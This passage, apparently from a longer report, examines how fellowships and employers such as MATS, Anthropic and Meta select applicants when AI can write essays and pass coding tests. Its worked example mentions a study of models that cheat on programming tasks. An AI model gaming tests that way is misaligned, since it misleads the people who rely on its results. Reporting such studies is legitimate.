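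Mentors rated only people MATS had admitted. If most of these people already had good records, the scores could do little to distinguish between them, and publication record might be a better predictor among all applicants. On the other hand, mentors' ratings on different qualities were mostly correlated, which suggests they reflected a general impression. A mentor who was impressed by a fellow's papers at the start may have stayed impressed.

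All the rated fellows applied when producing a paper still took more human work, before submissions surged in 2026. The summer 2026 cohort had only just started, so the analysis had no ratings for it. A committee can reasonably keep publication record as one consideration, but the old results may no longer hold. It also matters that people at MATS judged the records instead of just counting papers.

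### What funders and assessment bodies have done

Funders and journals outside machine learning have limited submissions too. Shah reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, accepts at most six grant applications per researcher per year. JPART, a public administration journal, allows each author three manuscripts a year, but only two if it rejects both without peer review. That seems sensible, because careless authors reach the limit sooner.

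Such limits reduce the number of applications to read, but reviewers can still judge applicants by counting their papers. Two older reforms address that problem. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), from 2012, asks institutions not to judge individual researchers by journal-based measures such as impact factors. Signatories to the 2022 agreement published by the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) commit to relying mainly on qualitative judgement, centred on peer review and supported by metrics.

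Both argued against counting before ChatGPT existed. AI strengthens their case, since a researcher can now raise the count with less effort. But it also makes their advice harder to follow, because qualitative judgement requires someone to read the work, and there is much more of it.

A recent "slow research" initiative in China shows how unpopular such a change can be. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) reports that the initiative asked academics not to judge applicants for graduate study by their number of papers. Public opinion turned sharply against it within a month, which surprised Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Undergraduates who slow down take a risk unless admissions committees actually stop counting papers, and students who have already worked hard for several papers have an obvious reason to object.

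### Question the candidate about one paper

A committee that can't read everything can still read one paper by each person on its shortlist:

1. Ask each candidate to name three papers in which they did a large part of the work, and choose one. Prefer a recent paper whose subject someone on the committee knows well.
2. Read the contribution statement and the AI disclosure, then the whole paper. If the paper went to ICLR, read the reviews as well. Look up a few of the references.
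3. Write down three decisions that the authors could have made differently, such as the choice of comparison, a measure of success or the point at which they stopped collecting data.
4. Ask the candidate why they made each decision, what they considered instead and who or what suggested it.
5. Ask what failed. Good questions are which experiment they abandoned, which result they stopped believing and what they would do differently now.
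6. If an important answer is unclear, ask to see the log, the notes or the commit behind it.

Questions about failures are useful because published papers usually leave failures out, so rereading the paper isn't enough to prepare for them. A candidate could still ask a model to invent plausible failures, which is why the last step matters. Forgetting the details of an old project is normal and shouldn't count much against anyone.

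Suppose the committee chooses the doctoral student's paper about models that cheat on programming tasks. She disclosed that she reported 18 of the agent's 41 runs and reran only the first two experiments. An interviewer could pick one of the 23 missing runs and ask why she left it out. A strong answer would be that the cheating rate looked too high, so she opened the output, found that the agent was counting crashed programs as cheating, and had it start again. If she says only that the agent recommended dropping the run, she has shown much less judgement, even though the paper is the same.

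The interviewer could also ask why she chose to rerun those two experiments. If the main conclusion depends on them, she used her limited time well. If they were just the quickest to run, she has been honest, but she may need closer supervision. The interviewer could then ask how she found the cause of the bug in the fifth experiment and what she checks now, because her answers are better evidence about her future work than the fact that she once missed a bug.

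Two hours of reading and a 45-minute conversation for each of ten shortlisted candidates take about 28 hours, plus the time of any other interviewers. This is a lot for a short internship but reasonable for a job that may last years. Candidates without papers can bring a thesis chapter or an unfinished project and answer the same questions about it.

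## Read written applications and set the AI rules for applicants

A committee can question ten shortlisted candidates for 45 minutes each, but not 2,000 applicants, so most programmes use written applications to decide whom to interview. These usually consist of a CV and a cover letter or a few short essays. AI has made the letters and essays weaker evidence, so programmes have to decide how much weight to give them and how much AI help to allow.

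### Proposals on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for small jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The researchers used a language model to score the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and understood its goal. Criteria about tailoring the proposal to the job counted double, and a proposal got no points on those criteria if it was almost identical to another by the same person.

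On this scale of 0 to 18, proposals averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT. Proposals written with an AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023 averaged 11.9 in the last four months of the data.

Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By spring 2024, the same change was worth a $14.85 cut. Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. It used to take effort, and applicants who made an effort also did the job better. Among people hired before ChatGPT, those whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert found no such relationship in the later data.

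The time someone spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all become alike. A reader may therefore see clear differences between letters and still be wrong to rely on them.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the older data, then removed the proposals from the model. Without them, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Part of this came from price competition, because abler workers tended to have higher costs. Fellowships don't take bids, so that part wouldn't apply there. The simulation also gives proposals no weight, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some.

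The real market seems to have done better than the simulation suggests. After ChatGPT's release, the share of jobs completed was 99% of its earlier level, and Cui and colleagues, who also used data from Freelancer.com, found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. These averages could hide a change in who gets the work, and AI may have helped weaker freelancers both apply for jobs and do them. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be more harmful where employers have fewer other credible signals. Freelancers have ratings from past jobs, but a recent graduate applying for a first research fellowship has little comparable evidence.

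AI weakens some parts of a letter more than others as evidence about the applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that models improve cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the improved letters win no extra interviews because the gains are mostly in standardized sections that have little influence on recruiters. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make screening more or less accurate, depending on how it changes the signals of applicants with different expertise.

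### Essays for a teaching fellowship

Fellowship essays take far longer to write than Freelancer.com proposals, which took about a minute and a half on average before ChatGPT. The experiment closest to fellowship applications involves a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) studied 697 applications from spring 2023, each with six essays. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged at least one essay in 60% of the applications, and 32% counted as entirely AI-written. It flagged none of the previous year's essays at the same threshold.

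Staff and former fellows graded each essay from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and so did GPT-4. Both gave AI-written essays higher grades, by about 10% from the human graders and 13% from GPT-4. The human graders' grades were at first as generous as GPT-4's, but the graders became more sceptical as they read more applications, although nobody had told them to consider AI use.

It isn't clear that their scepticism improved the selection. Applicants who passed the essay stage spent a day on a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview, with assessors who had not graded their essays. When human grades alone decided who went through, 20% of applicants with AI-written applications got an offer, compared with 21% of the others. That group included only about 60 AI-written applications, so the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points in either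 direction. When GPT-4's grades decided, about 43% of applicants with AI-written applications got an offer, compared with 37% of the others. In that group, 93% of applicants passed the essay stage, so the offer rates depended mostly on who came to the assessment day and how they did there.

The result was different in the largest group, where people graded each essay, saw GPT-4's grade and could then revise their own. Applicants with AI-written applications were 13 percentage points less likely to get an offer than the others. Awuah and colleagues attribute this gap to the graders, who overruled GPT-4 more often when an essay was AI-written.

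GPT-4 also seems to have graded the essays better than people did. Of the applicants it graded, 39% got an offer, compared with 21% of those graded only by people. It let far more applicants through, but its highest-ranked applicants also did better than those whom people ranked highest. When two people graded the same answer, they gave it the same grade only 44% of the time.

The applicants in Ghana were would-be teachers in the first months after ChatGPT came out, and AI use was not a grading criterion. Under a ban, the people who use AI are those willing to break a rule, and they may differ from these applicants. But the results are a reason not to treat AI-written text by itself as evidence of a weak candidate.

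### When some applicants are much better at using AI

If AI improved every essay by the same amount, a programme could raise its standards and select the same people. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that selection is difficult because applicants differ in how easily they can make themselves look better than they are.

In their model, each applicant has a true quality *x*, which the employer can't see, and submits a report *r*. Exaggerating takes more effort the further *r* is above *x*, and less for someone with a high manipulation ability, *θ* (theta). Suppose every applicant values a place at 1 and exaggerating takes ((*r* − *x*) ÷ *θ*)² of effort, measured in the same units. Nobody would exaggerate by more than *θ* points, because the effort would outweigh the value of the place.

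If *θ* is 2 for everyone, a programme that requires a report of 9 selects exactly the people whose true quality is at least 7. If AI raises everyone's *θ* to 5, the programme can require 12 and select the same people. But if *θ* ranges from 1 to 8, an applicant with a true quality of 5 can reach 12, while one with a true quality of 8 may reach only 9.

Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best possible rule gets closer to ignoring the reports and selecting on what the employer can observe directly, such as credentials and work history. In the meantime, they recommend admitting people with strong records without any extra writing and letting some of the others earn a place through a demanding written report. This also spares many applicants from writing essays that would hardly affect the decision.

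The result depends on the assumption that, among people with similar records, skill at exaggerating is unrelated to the quality the employer wants. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a CV with AI is unrelated to how well they operate. For a researcher who will direct agents, the two skills probably overlap. Publication lists have also become easier to inflate, so the record isn't entirely separate from the applicant's own report. Still, a fellowship could reasonably send applicants with clearly strong records straight to mentors and save its essay questions for newcomers, who have few other ways to show what they can do.

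### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS, the AI safety fellowship whose data on publication records appeared earlier, has one of the few public analyses of AI text in research applications, an unsigned piece from May 2026 titled *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* MATS says it usually selects about 4–7% of applicants, and it describes its summer 2026 programme as its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

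About 2,200 people applied, and selection had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked broad research areas. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against rubrics. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a field distant from the mentors' work counted for only 60% of its normal value. About 600 people went through.
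3. Applicants chose particular mentors or groups of mentors, who reviewed the applications and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120 offers.

Mentors can gather more evidence before they decide. MATS says that mentors in its winter 2027 programme often interview applicants or set work tests during the last stage.

If a model scores the applications, an applicant's score may depend on which model they used to write theirs. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models score them. The scoring models largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and they ranked two small models that run on an ordinary laptop last. Several also favoured their own letters.

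When the scoring models were also given the CV, the advantage of the most favoured writing model fell by about three-quarters. But in the worst combination, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates still lost their place to weaker ones only because of the model that wrote their letters. Applicants who can't pay for a leading model are most likely to lose out. A programme can test for this by having several models rewrite the same answers and comparing the scores.

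### What MATS found about AI text

MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram and counted an answer as flagged if its AI score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Of 2,104 applicants with enough text to check, 772 (37%) had at least one flagged answer. The rate was about 51% for questions on technical governance, 33–38% for those on experimental research, and 7–12% for writing samples. Different people answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that some questions encourage AI use more than others.

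The question that covered the most applicants asked them to explain their reasoning. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the 430 people whose answers Pangram flagged for AI text, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 people in whose answers it found no AI text. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The detector was a poor way to sort applicants, though. When MATS used each person's highest AI score on any answer to predict whether a mentor would rank them, the AUC was 0.574, not much better than chance (0.5). Rejecting everyone with a flagged reasoning answer would have left MATS with 22% fewer applications to read, but it would have lost about 22 of the 172 people whom mentors ranked, or 13%. Rejecting the same number of applicants at random would have lost 22% of the ranked people.

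The analysis can't establish why flagged applicants did worse. Mentors may have disliked the prose, weaker applicants may have been more likely to use AI, or the AI-written answers may have been worse. The model also gave flagged applicants slightly lower scores, so the difference doesn't come only from mentors' tastes. An overview by MATS says the selection process implicitly penalized AI text, but the detailed analysis says it can't distinguish a penalty from lower quality.

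Being ranked is also a selection outcome and doesn't measure how well someone would have done as a fellow. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application features together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Even a process that predicted mentors' choices perfectly could therefore predict later performance poorly. The experiment in Ghana had a better outcome measure, a day of in-person assessment. There, AI-written applications led to offers about as often as the others when people or GPT-4 graded alone, but less often when people graded with GPT-4's help.

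### Ask for details that a reader can check

In Ghana, AI-written essays were 11% longer than the others but 55% less likely to contain specific information, such as the applicant's university. A question like "Why do you want to work on AI safety?" tends to get a general answer, which a model can write for anyone. It is better to ask applicants to describe one decision they made in their work, what they considered instead and what happened next, and to link to the result if there is one.

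The doctoral student from the earlier example could describe how she caught her agent counting crashed programs as cheating. A model could polish her account but couldn't have supplied the facts without her. Another applicant could have a model invent a similar story, so the answer is most useful if an interviewer can ask about it later.

Readers should score the decision and ignore the prose. Two people should read any answer that could determine whether an applicant goes through, because the graders in Ghana often disagreed. For jobs that justify the cost, Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin suggests live conversations, tests and short trial contracts. In these contracts, someone does the first 10% of a job before the employer commits to the rest.

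### Current rules for applicants

The simplest rule is a ban. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* bars applicants to the winter 2027 programme from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form permits it. MATS monitors for AI use and may disqualify applicants. Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship programme at Stanford, bans AI drafts, outlines and substantial rewriting, but allows help with brainstorming and grammar. It gives applicants a useful test for unclear cases, which is whether they could acceptably ask a mentor or friend to do the same thing.

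Other programmes allow more. In its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials*, the American atmospheric research organisation UCAR lets applicants use AI as they would a colleague or proofreader, and not all of its programmes require disclosure. The Goldwater Scholarship, for American science students, allows AI if the applicant's university does. According to the foundation's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the application form includes a question about AI use from 2026. Reviewers see the answer but are supposed to judge applicants only on the usual criteria.

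Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, varies its rule by hiring stage. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write a first draft themselves and then encourages them to refine it with Claude. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says so.

| Rule | Enforcement | People who write English as a second language | Likeness to research work |
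|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | Relies on a detector, which careful users can evade | Lose help with language unless the rule exempts it | Low, except for thinking without help |
| Allow AI | Needs none | Get the help they need | High, but written answers say less about the applicant |
| Allow AI with disclosure | Relies on honesty | Get help, but may lose credit for admitting it | High |
| Vary by stage | Easy in live interviews, hard for written answers | Can get help where language isn't being tested | Can match each stage to a part of the job |

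### Choosing a rule

A ban is easy to understand, probably deters some people, and makes sense for a programme that wants to know how applicants think without help. But it gives an advantage to anyone who breaks it without being caught, and Pangram misses most text from some newer models.

Under a ban, the share of applicants falsely accused can also exceed the detector's error rate per answer. Suppose 1,300 people write five answers each without AI, and the detector wrongly flags one answer in 200. If its mistakes are independent, about 2.5% of these people, or 32, will have at least one flagged answer. If the detector wrongly flagged only one answer in 1,000, six or seven people would still face a false accusation. A programme should therefore hear from applicants before disqualifying them over a single flagged answer.

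Many applicants with flagged answers will have used AI only for their English. MATS warns about false positives for non-native writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly for editing. A strict ban on language help is easiest to justify when the programme has to assess English. Mathcamp's *Policy on Getting Help on Written Responses*, from a mathematics summer camp, allows grammar checkers but asks that the writing reflect applicants' current English, because participants will use English all day. An AI safety fellowship also needs people who can discuss research in English, but it can check that in an interview, so penalizing applicants for having a model correct their grammar seems pointless.

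The programme would learn from disclosures how applicants use AI, but the experiments on disclosure suggest that readers may mark honest applicants down. The Goldwater Scholarship's instruction to reviewers may not prevent this, since reviewers can't easily forget what they have read. It would be safer to collect the disclosure and hide it from whoever scores the answers.

It makes sense to allow AI in some tests, because researchers use models every day and the tests should resemble the job. This is a weaker argument for letting a model write the essays. A mentor who asks why an applicant finds a problem important wants to learn about the applicant, and most models can produce several plausible reasons for anyone.

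It therefore seems best to vary the rule by stage. For written applications, Anthropic has applicants write a draft themselves and then lets them polish it with AI. This helps people with their English, but they still have to supply their own thoughts. The programme can't fully enforce this rule, but it can limit the effect of violations by giving written answers little weight and asking applicants about them later. A ban on AI is more defensible if the written answers alone decide who gets a place, but then the selection process probably needs to change.

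### A sample rule

A fellowship could adapt this text:

> Please write the first draft of each answer yourself, in any language. You may then use AI to translate it, correct the grammar or make it clearer, but please do not use AI to supply the ideas, reasons or experiences in your answer. We do not score writing style. Please tell us in one sentence which AI tools you used and what for. The people who score your answers will not see this. Please keep your first draft, because we may ask for it. We will tell you whether you may use AI in each work test. If we do not, please work without it. You may use AI to prepare for interviews but not during them, unless we have agreed to it as a disability accommodation. We use a model to help score applications, and people make all final decisions. We may also use an AI-text detector, but we will never reject you because of its score alone. If we have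 doubts about an answer, we will ask you about it in a short call, and we may reject your application if we then conclude that AI supplied the substance of the answer.

Someone could fake a first draft, so the call is the more important check. It should cover the content of the answer, such as why the applicant preferred one experiment to another, rather than who wrote it, because honest applicants can't prove that they wrote their own sentences.

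A ten-minute call with each of the 772 MATS applicants whom Pangram flagged would have taken 129 hours. The programme can save most of that time by calling only the flagged applicants who would otherwise reach the last stage. If 600 people would reach that stage and Pangram flagged 30% of them, the calls would take 30 hours.

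## Test coding and technical skill

Applicants who pass the written stage often take a coding test next. These tests used to be among the more reliable parts of an application, because graders could easily check whether a program worked, and few people could write a working one without knowing how to program. Models now pass most of these tests. The link between high scores and better research later on is also less certain than it looks.

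### Anthropic's take-home test

In late 2023, Anthropic needed more performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips that train models, and it had more promising candidates than it could interview. Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he spent two weeks designing a take-home test to find the best of them. Candidates do the test unsupervised, in their own time. More than 1,000 people have since taken it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

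He wrote a program that simulates an imaginary accelerator, a chip built for fast parallel arithmetic. Candidates get working but slow code for this chip and have to make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The code moves a batch of inputs through a tree, a structure that branches at every step. At first it does one thing at a time, but the chip can work in parallel in several ways:

- It can start several instructions in the same cycle, such as an addition and a load from memory, if neither needs the other's result.
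- One instruction can act on a whole row of numbers.
- In the original version, the chip had several cores that could share the work.

Suppose a program has to do 12 separate additions. Done one at a time, they take 12 cycles. If each instruction does four additions and the chip can start three instructions per cycle, they take one cycle. Traversing a tree is harder to speed up, because where an input goes next depends on the result of the last step. Candidates also have to decide what to keep in the chip's fast working memory.

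Hume wanted the test to resemble the job without depending on a single insight or on knowledge of deep learning. Candidates had four hours and could use AI, which Anthropic usually forbids in take-home tests. The early results were encouraging. The top scorer in the first group joined in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little else on their CVs to recommend them. But these are anecdotes about people Anthropic hired, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

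### What each Claude model did to the test

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume started the new version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the test, the new starting code took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the 147,734 that the slow code takes. He also removed the multiple cores, because Claude had already solved that part, and put more weight on clever ideas than on debugging or writing a lot of code. He cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks.

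The two-hour version of the test remained usable for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that made it possible. After two hours it had matched the best human result in that time, from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4. The hint gave the model an advantage that candidates didn't have, but Anthropic then confirmed that it could beat people in two hours by running it in a harness, a program that keeps a model trying and testing solutions.

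Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He objected, partly because he thought a ban would be hard to enforce. He also felt that, since people still do important work at Anthropic with AI's help, he should be able to find a test that let them distinguish themselves with the same help.

Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude did alone. He objected that Claude works too fast. People typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, so a candidate who tried to direct Claude would always be catching up with what it had already done. The candidate's best strategy might be to sit back and watch, in which case the score wouldn't measure the candidate's skill.

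His first attempt at a replacement was a problem from his own work, rearranging a grid of data without several reads competing for the same part of the memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, and the model got stuck at first but solved it when he gave it more time to think. He concluded that the problem was a bad choice, because engineers working on many kinds of chip have struggled with it and Claude could draw on what they had written.

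Hume then looked for something unfamiliar, and the third version consists of puzzles inspired by programming games from the studio Zachtronics. Candidates have a tiny instruction set and must solve each puzzle in as few instructions as possible. In one Zachtronics game, each chip has room for about ten instructions and one or two stored numbers, so players sometimes have to store information in the program's current position. The test comes with no debugging tools. Candidates can add print statements or ask a model to build a debugger, and Hume is partly assessing their judgement about this.

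Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried it on, and his colleagues could outperform it on the full set. He says early scores match the quality of candidates' past work, though he gives no figures. But the puzzles, which use only ten instructions, are unlike performance engineers' daily work, which now involves more hard debugging, system design, and checking and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills difficult to test objectively in a short time. He regrets that the new test resembles the job less than the original did, and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

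The puzzles may also favor people who play such games for fun. The puzzles were designed to defeat one model, and several stronger ones have come out since.

### What newer models have done

When Hume published his account in January 2026, Anthropic released the original problem for anyone to try without a time limit. The released version uses the chip from the two-hour test but starts from the slow code. The results below come from Anthropic, Yi's *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which accompanies a public leaderboard. Fewer cycles are better.

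| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness |
| 1,990 | GLM 5.2 | One prompt, three hours |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session; about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Far more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,523 | GPT-5.4 | About two hours in one session |
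| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,404 | GLM 5.2 | Repeated attempts over 48 hours |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One prompt, three hours |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |
| 1,347 | GPT-5.4 | Later in the same session |
| 1,280 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Continuing from GPT-5.4's solution |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One prompt, four hours |

Yi wrote only about five short sentences during the GPT-5.4 run, mostly "keep going". A candidate who did the same could have beaten the best two-hour human result without understanding anything about the chip.

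Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs and may not be reproducible. The problem has also been public since January, and *CORAL (2026)* already uses it as a benchmark for agents, so newer models may have learned from published solutions. That matters less to an employer than to someone measuring progress in AI, because a candidate who hands in the model's code gets the same score whether or not the model learned from those solutions.

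Anthropic invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a CV. Hume had rejected this "beat the model" rule for the two-hour test, but it made more sense without a time limit. Now a single prompt can be enough to qualify. The fastest human solution was far ahead of Claude's best in January, but Anthropic has not said what it was, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

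Skilled engineers still outperform AI agents on some real programs. *KernelShift (2026)* had agents speed up kernels, the small routines in which a program does most of its calculation. Agents easily beat experts where the experts had barely improved on plain code, typically by a factor of six on one routine. But on two kinds of routine that experts had already made 25 to 29 times faster, agents reached only 57% to 69% of the experts' speed. The agents also rarely looked at the machine code compiled from their programs, which experts often do. A test that lasts a few hours may be too short for even a very good engineer to show this kind of skill.

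### Did coding scores predict good fellows?

A coding test was an obvious choice for Anthropic, which wanted engineers, but it is a less obvious one for a research fellowship. Applicants to three MATS cohorts took the same test from CodeSignal, a company that sells coding assessments. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who was admitted and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put fellows in the same order as the ratings did, and 0 would mean no relationship. The approximate 95% ranges are calculated from the number of fellows.

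| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows compared | Correlation with ratings | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

The scores predicted admission fairly well, but this is weak evidence that the test is good. Reviewers probably looked at the scores when deciding whom to admit, so the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test. MATS also gave a zero to anyone flagged for cheating, which would have made it easier to predict who was turned down.

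The scores did not predict mentors' ratings at all. MATS calls this "a robust finding" and treats it as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. That conclusion may be right, but the evidence is less direct than it seems because mentors could rate only admitted applicants.

### The effect of rating only those admitted

As with publication records, fellows' scores differ less than those of all applicants, which makes the correlation with ratings lower than it would be in the whole pool. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of fellows' scores divided by that of all applicants' scores, the correlation among fellows is

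*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, which would make the test useful, and a programme admits the top tenth of applicants by test score. With normally distributed scores, *u* is about 0.41, and the correlation among those admitted falls to 0.164 ÷ 0.931, or about 0.18. A study of 70 fellows would find a statistically significant correlation less than a third of the time.

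This explains why one disappointing cohort is weak evidence, but it doesn't fully explain disappointing results in three. The three cohorts have 198 fellows in total and an average correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% range from roughly −0.23 to 0.05, which excludes 0.18. MATS also didn't select purely by score, or the AUC for admission would have been 1. Fellows' scores were therefore more spread out than in the example, so a true correlation of 0.4 should have shrunk less.

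Selection on other qualities can distort the result further and even reverse it. Suppose a programme scores applicants on coding and research and admits anyone with a total of at least 14. Their later performance depends on both, but research counts for three times as much. There are equal numbers of four kinds of applicant:

| Coding | Research | Total | Admitted? | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
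| 9 | 9 | 18 | Yes | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 14 | Yes | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | Yes | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | No | 5 |

Among all applicants, strong coders would perform better, averaging 7.5 against 6.5 for weak coders. Among those admitted, strong coders would still average 7.5, but weak coders would average 8, because they got in only if they were good at research. In the programme's data, coding scores would predict admission with an AUC of 0.83 but seem to make fellows slightly worse.

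Something like this may have happened at MATS. Of the qualities mentors rated in fellows, alignment with MATS's mission had the most consistent negative correlations with the coding score (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Applicants with poor coding scores may have needed to be unusually committed to the mission to get in.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could hide. Suppose MATS admits the top tenth of applicants on an overall judgement that correlates at 0.6 with mentors' ratings. Coding scores would need to correlate at about 0.42 with that judgement to predict admission as well as they did. A correlation of 0.4 between coding scores and ratings among all applicants would then fall to about 0.25 among fellows, which is well outside the range for the three cohorts. A correlation of 0.25 would fall to about 0.05, which is just about compatible with that range. The test might therefore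 be a modest predictor among all applicants, but it is unlikely to be a strong one. This assumes that the fellows in the comparison are typical. Between a quarter and a third of rated fellows were left out of it, presumably because they had no coding score.

MATS used a different coding test in summer 2026. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the test had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting whether a mentor would rank an applicant. Adding the coding score to the main application score raised the AUC only from 0.677 to 0.688, which could be due to chance. These applicants had already passed a screen that included technical skill, so this result probably understates the test's value too.

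It seems reasonable to stop ranking applicants by coding scores, as MATS suggests. The data can't rule out that a low pass mark would be useful, because few people with very poor scores were admitted and rated. A programme could test this further by hiding one cohort's coding scores from reviewers and mentors, then comparing the scores with the fellows' ratings. Reviewers and mentors would still select for related skills, but fellows' coding scores would vary more.

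### Supervised tests without AI

Many employers have responded to AI by watching candidates more closely. In an October survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, about 70% had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) reports that 34% of hiring leaders surveyed by CoderPad, which sells interview software, did not allow AI in interviews and assessments.

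The trading firm Jane Street still holds most of its coding interviews without AI. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026) says the firm wants people with good instincts for building software and doesn't need a language model to evaluate that. The firm is also trying out interviews for student candidates that involve less coding and more design, code checking and use of models.

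In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) takes the opposite view. Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, dropped coding interviews for his own team in October. He used to find them a weak but useful predictor, but says Claude is now better than people at the small exercises he set. He adds that his most effective engineers succeed whether or not they are good at such tests. His evidence has the same weakness as the MATS data, because he sees only the people who were hired, most of whom presumably passed a coding interview. According to TechSpot, he hasn't settled on a replacement and looks for small prototypes that show taste and clear thinking. But a model can build most of a prototype, so he would still have to ask who made the decisions.

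An interview question that a model can solve can still be useful when candidates don't have access to one. Hume still uses a live question that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between them, since his team's other live questions are no harder for models. However, a research group that lets agents write its code has less need for someone who can write a sorting routine from memory. It needs people who can read a page of code and predict what it will do, which a short supervised test can check.

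### Interviews with AI allowed

Meta began introducing coding interviews with an AI assistant in October 2025. King describes the format in *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*, based on candidates' reports. The new interview replaces one of two coding interviews, and candidates still do the other without AI. In the new one, they have 60 minutes to work on an unfamiliar project with several files. The assistant can read the files but can't edit them, so candidates have to copy or type any code it suggests.

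The interview has three parts. Candidates fix a bug, in some cases without AI, then write a substantial new feature, and finally make it work on larger inputs. In one problem, the best method depends on whether the input has many short words or a few long ones. Candidates who noticed this did well, even if they had no time to write both versions. Some candidates got offers without finishing the last part.

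Meta grades its AI-assisted coding interviews on problem solving, code quality, verification and communication, as it does its ordinary ones. One candidate received negative feedback for relying heavily on AI in a way that hurt the solution. Another, who got an offer, told the assistant exactly what to build and had it write one small function at a time so that she could check each one.

Several candidates found the assistant much less helpful than in the practice session. For one, it repeatedly got a simple maze problem wrong. King reports a theory that Meta instructs it not to point out bugs or offer complete solutions. If so, the interview is a better test of whether candidates notice bad output than of how they would work with a good model. An internal source also told him that Meta has only about nine problems. Candidates discuss them online, so some may arrive with a solution prepared.

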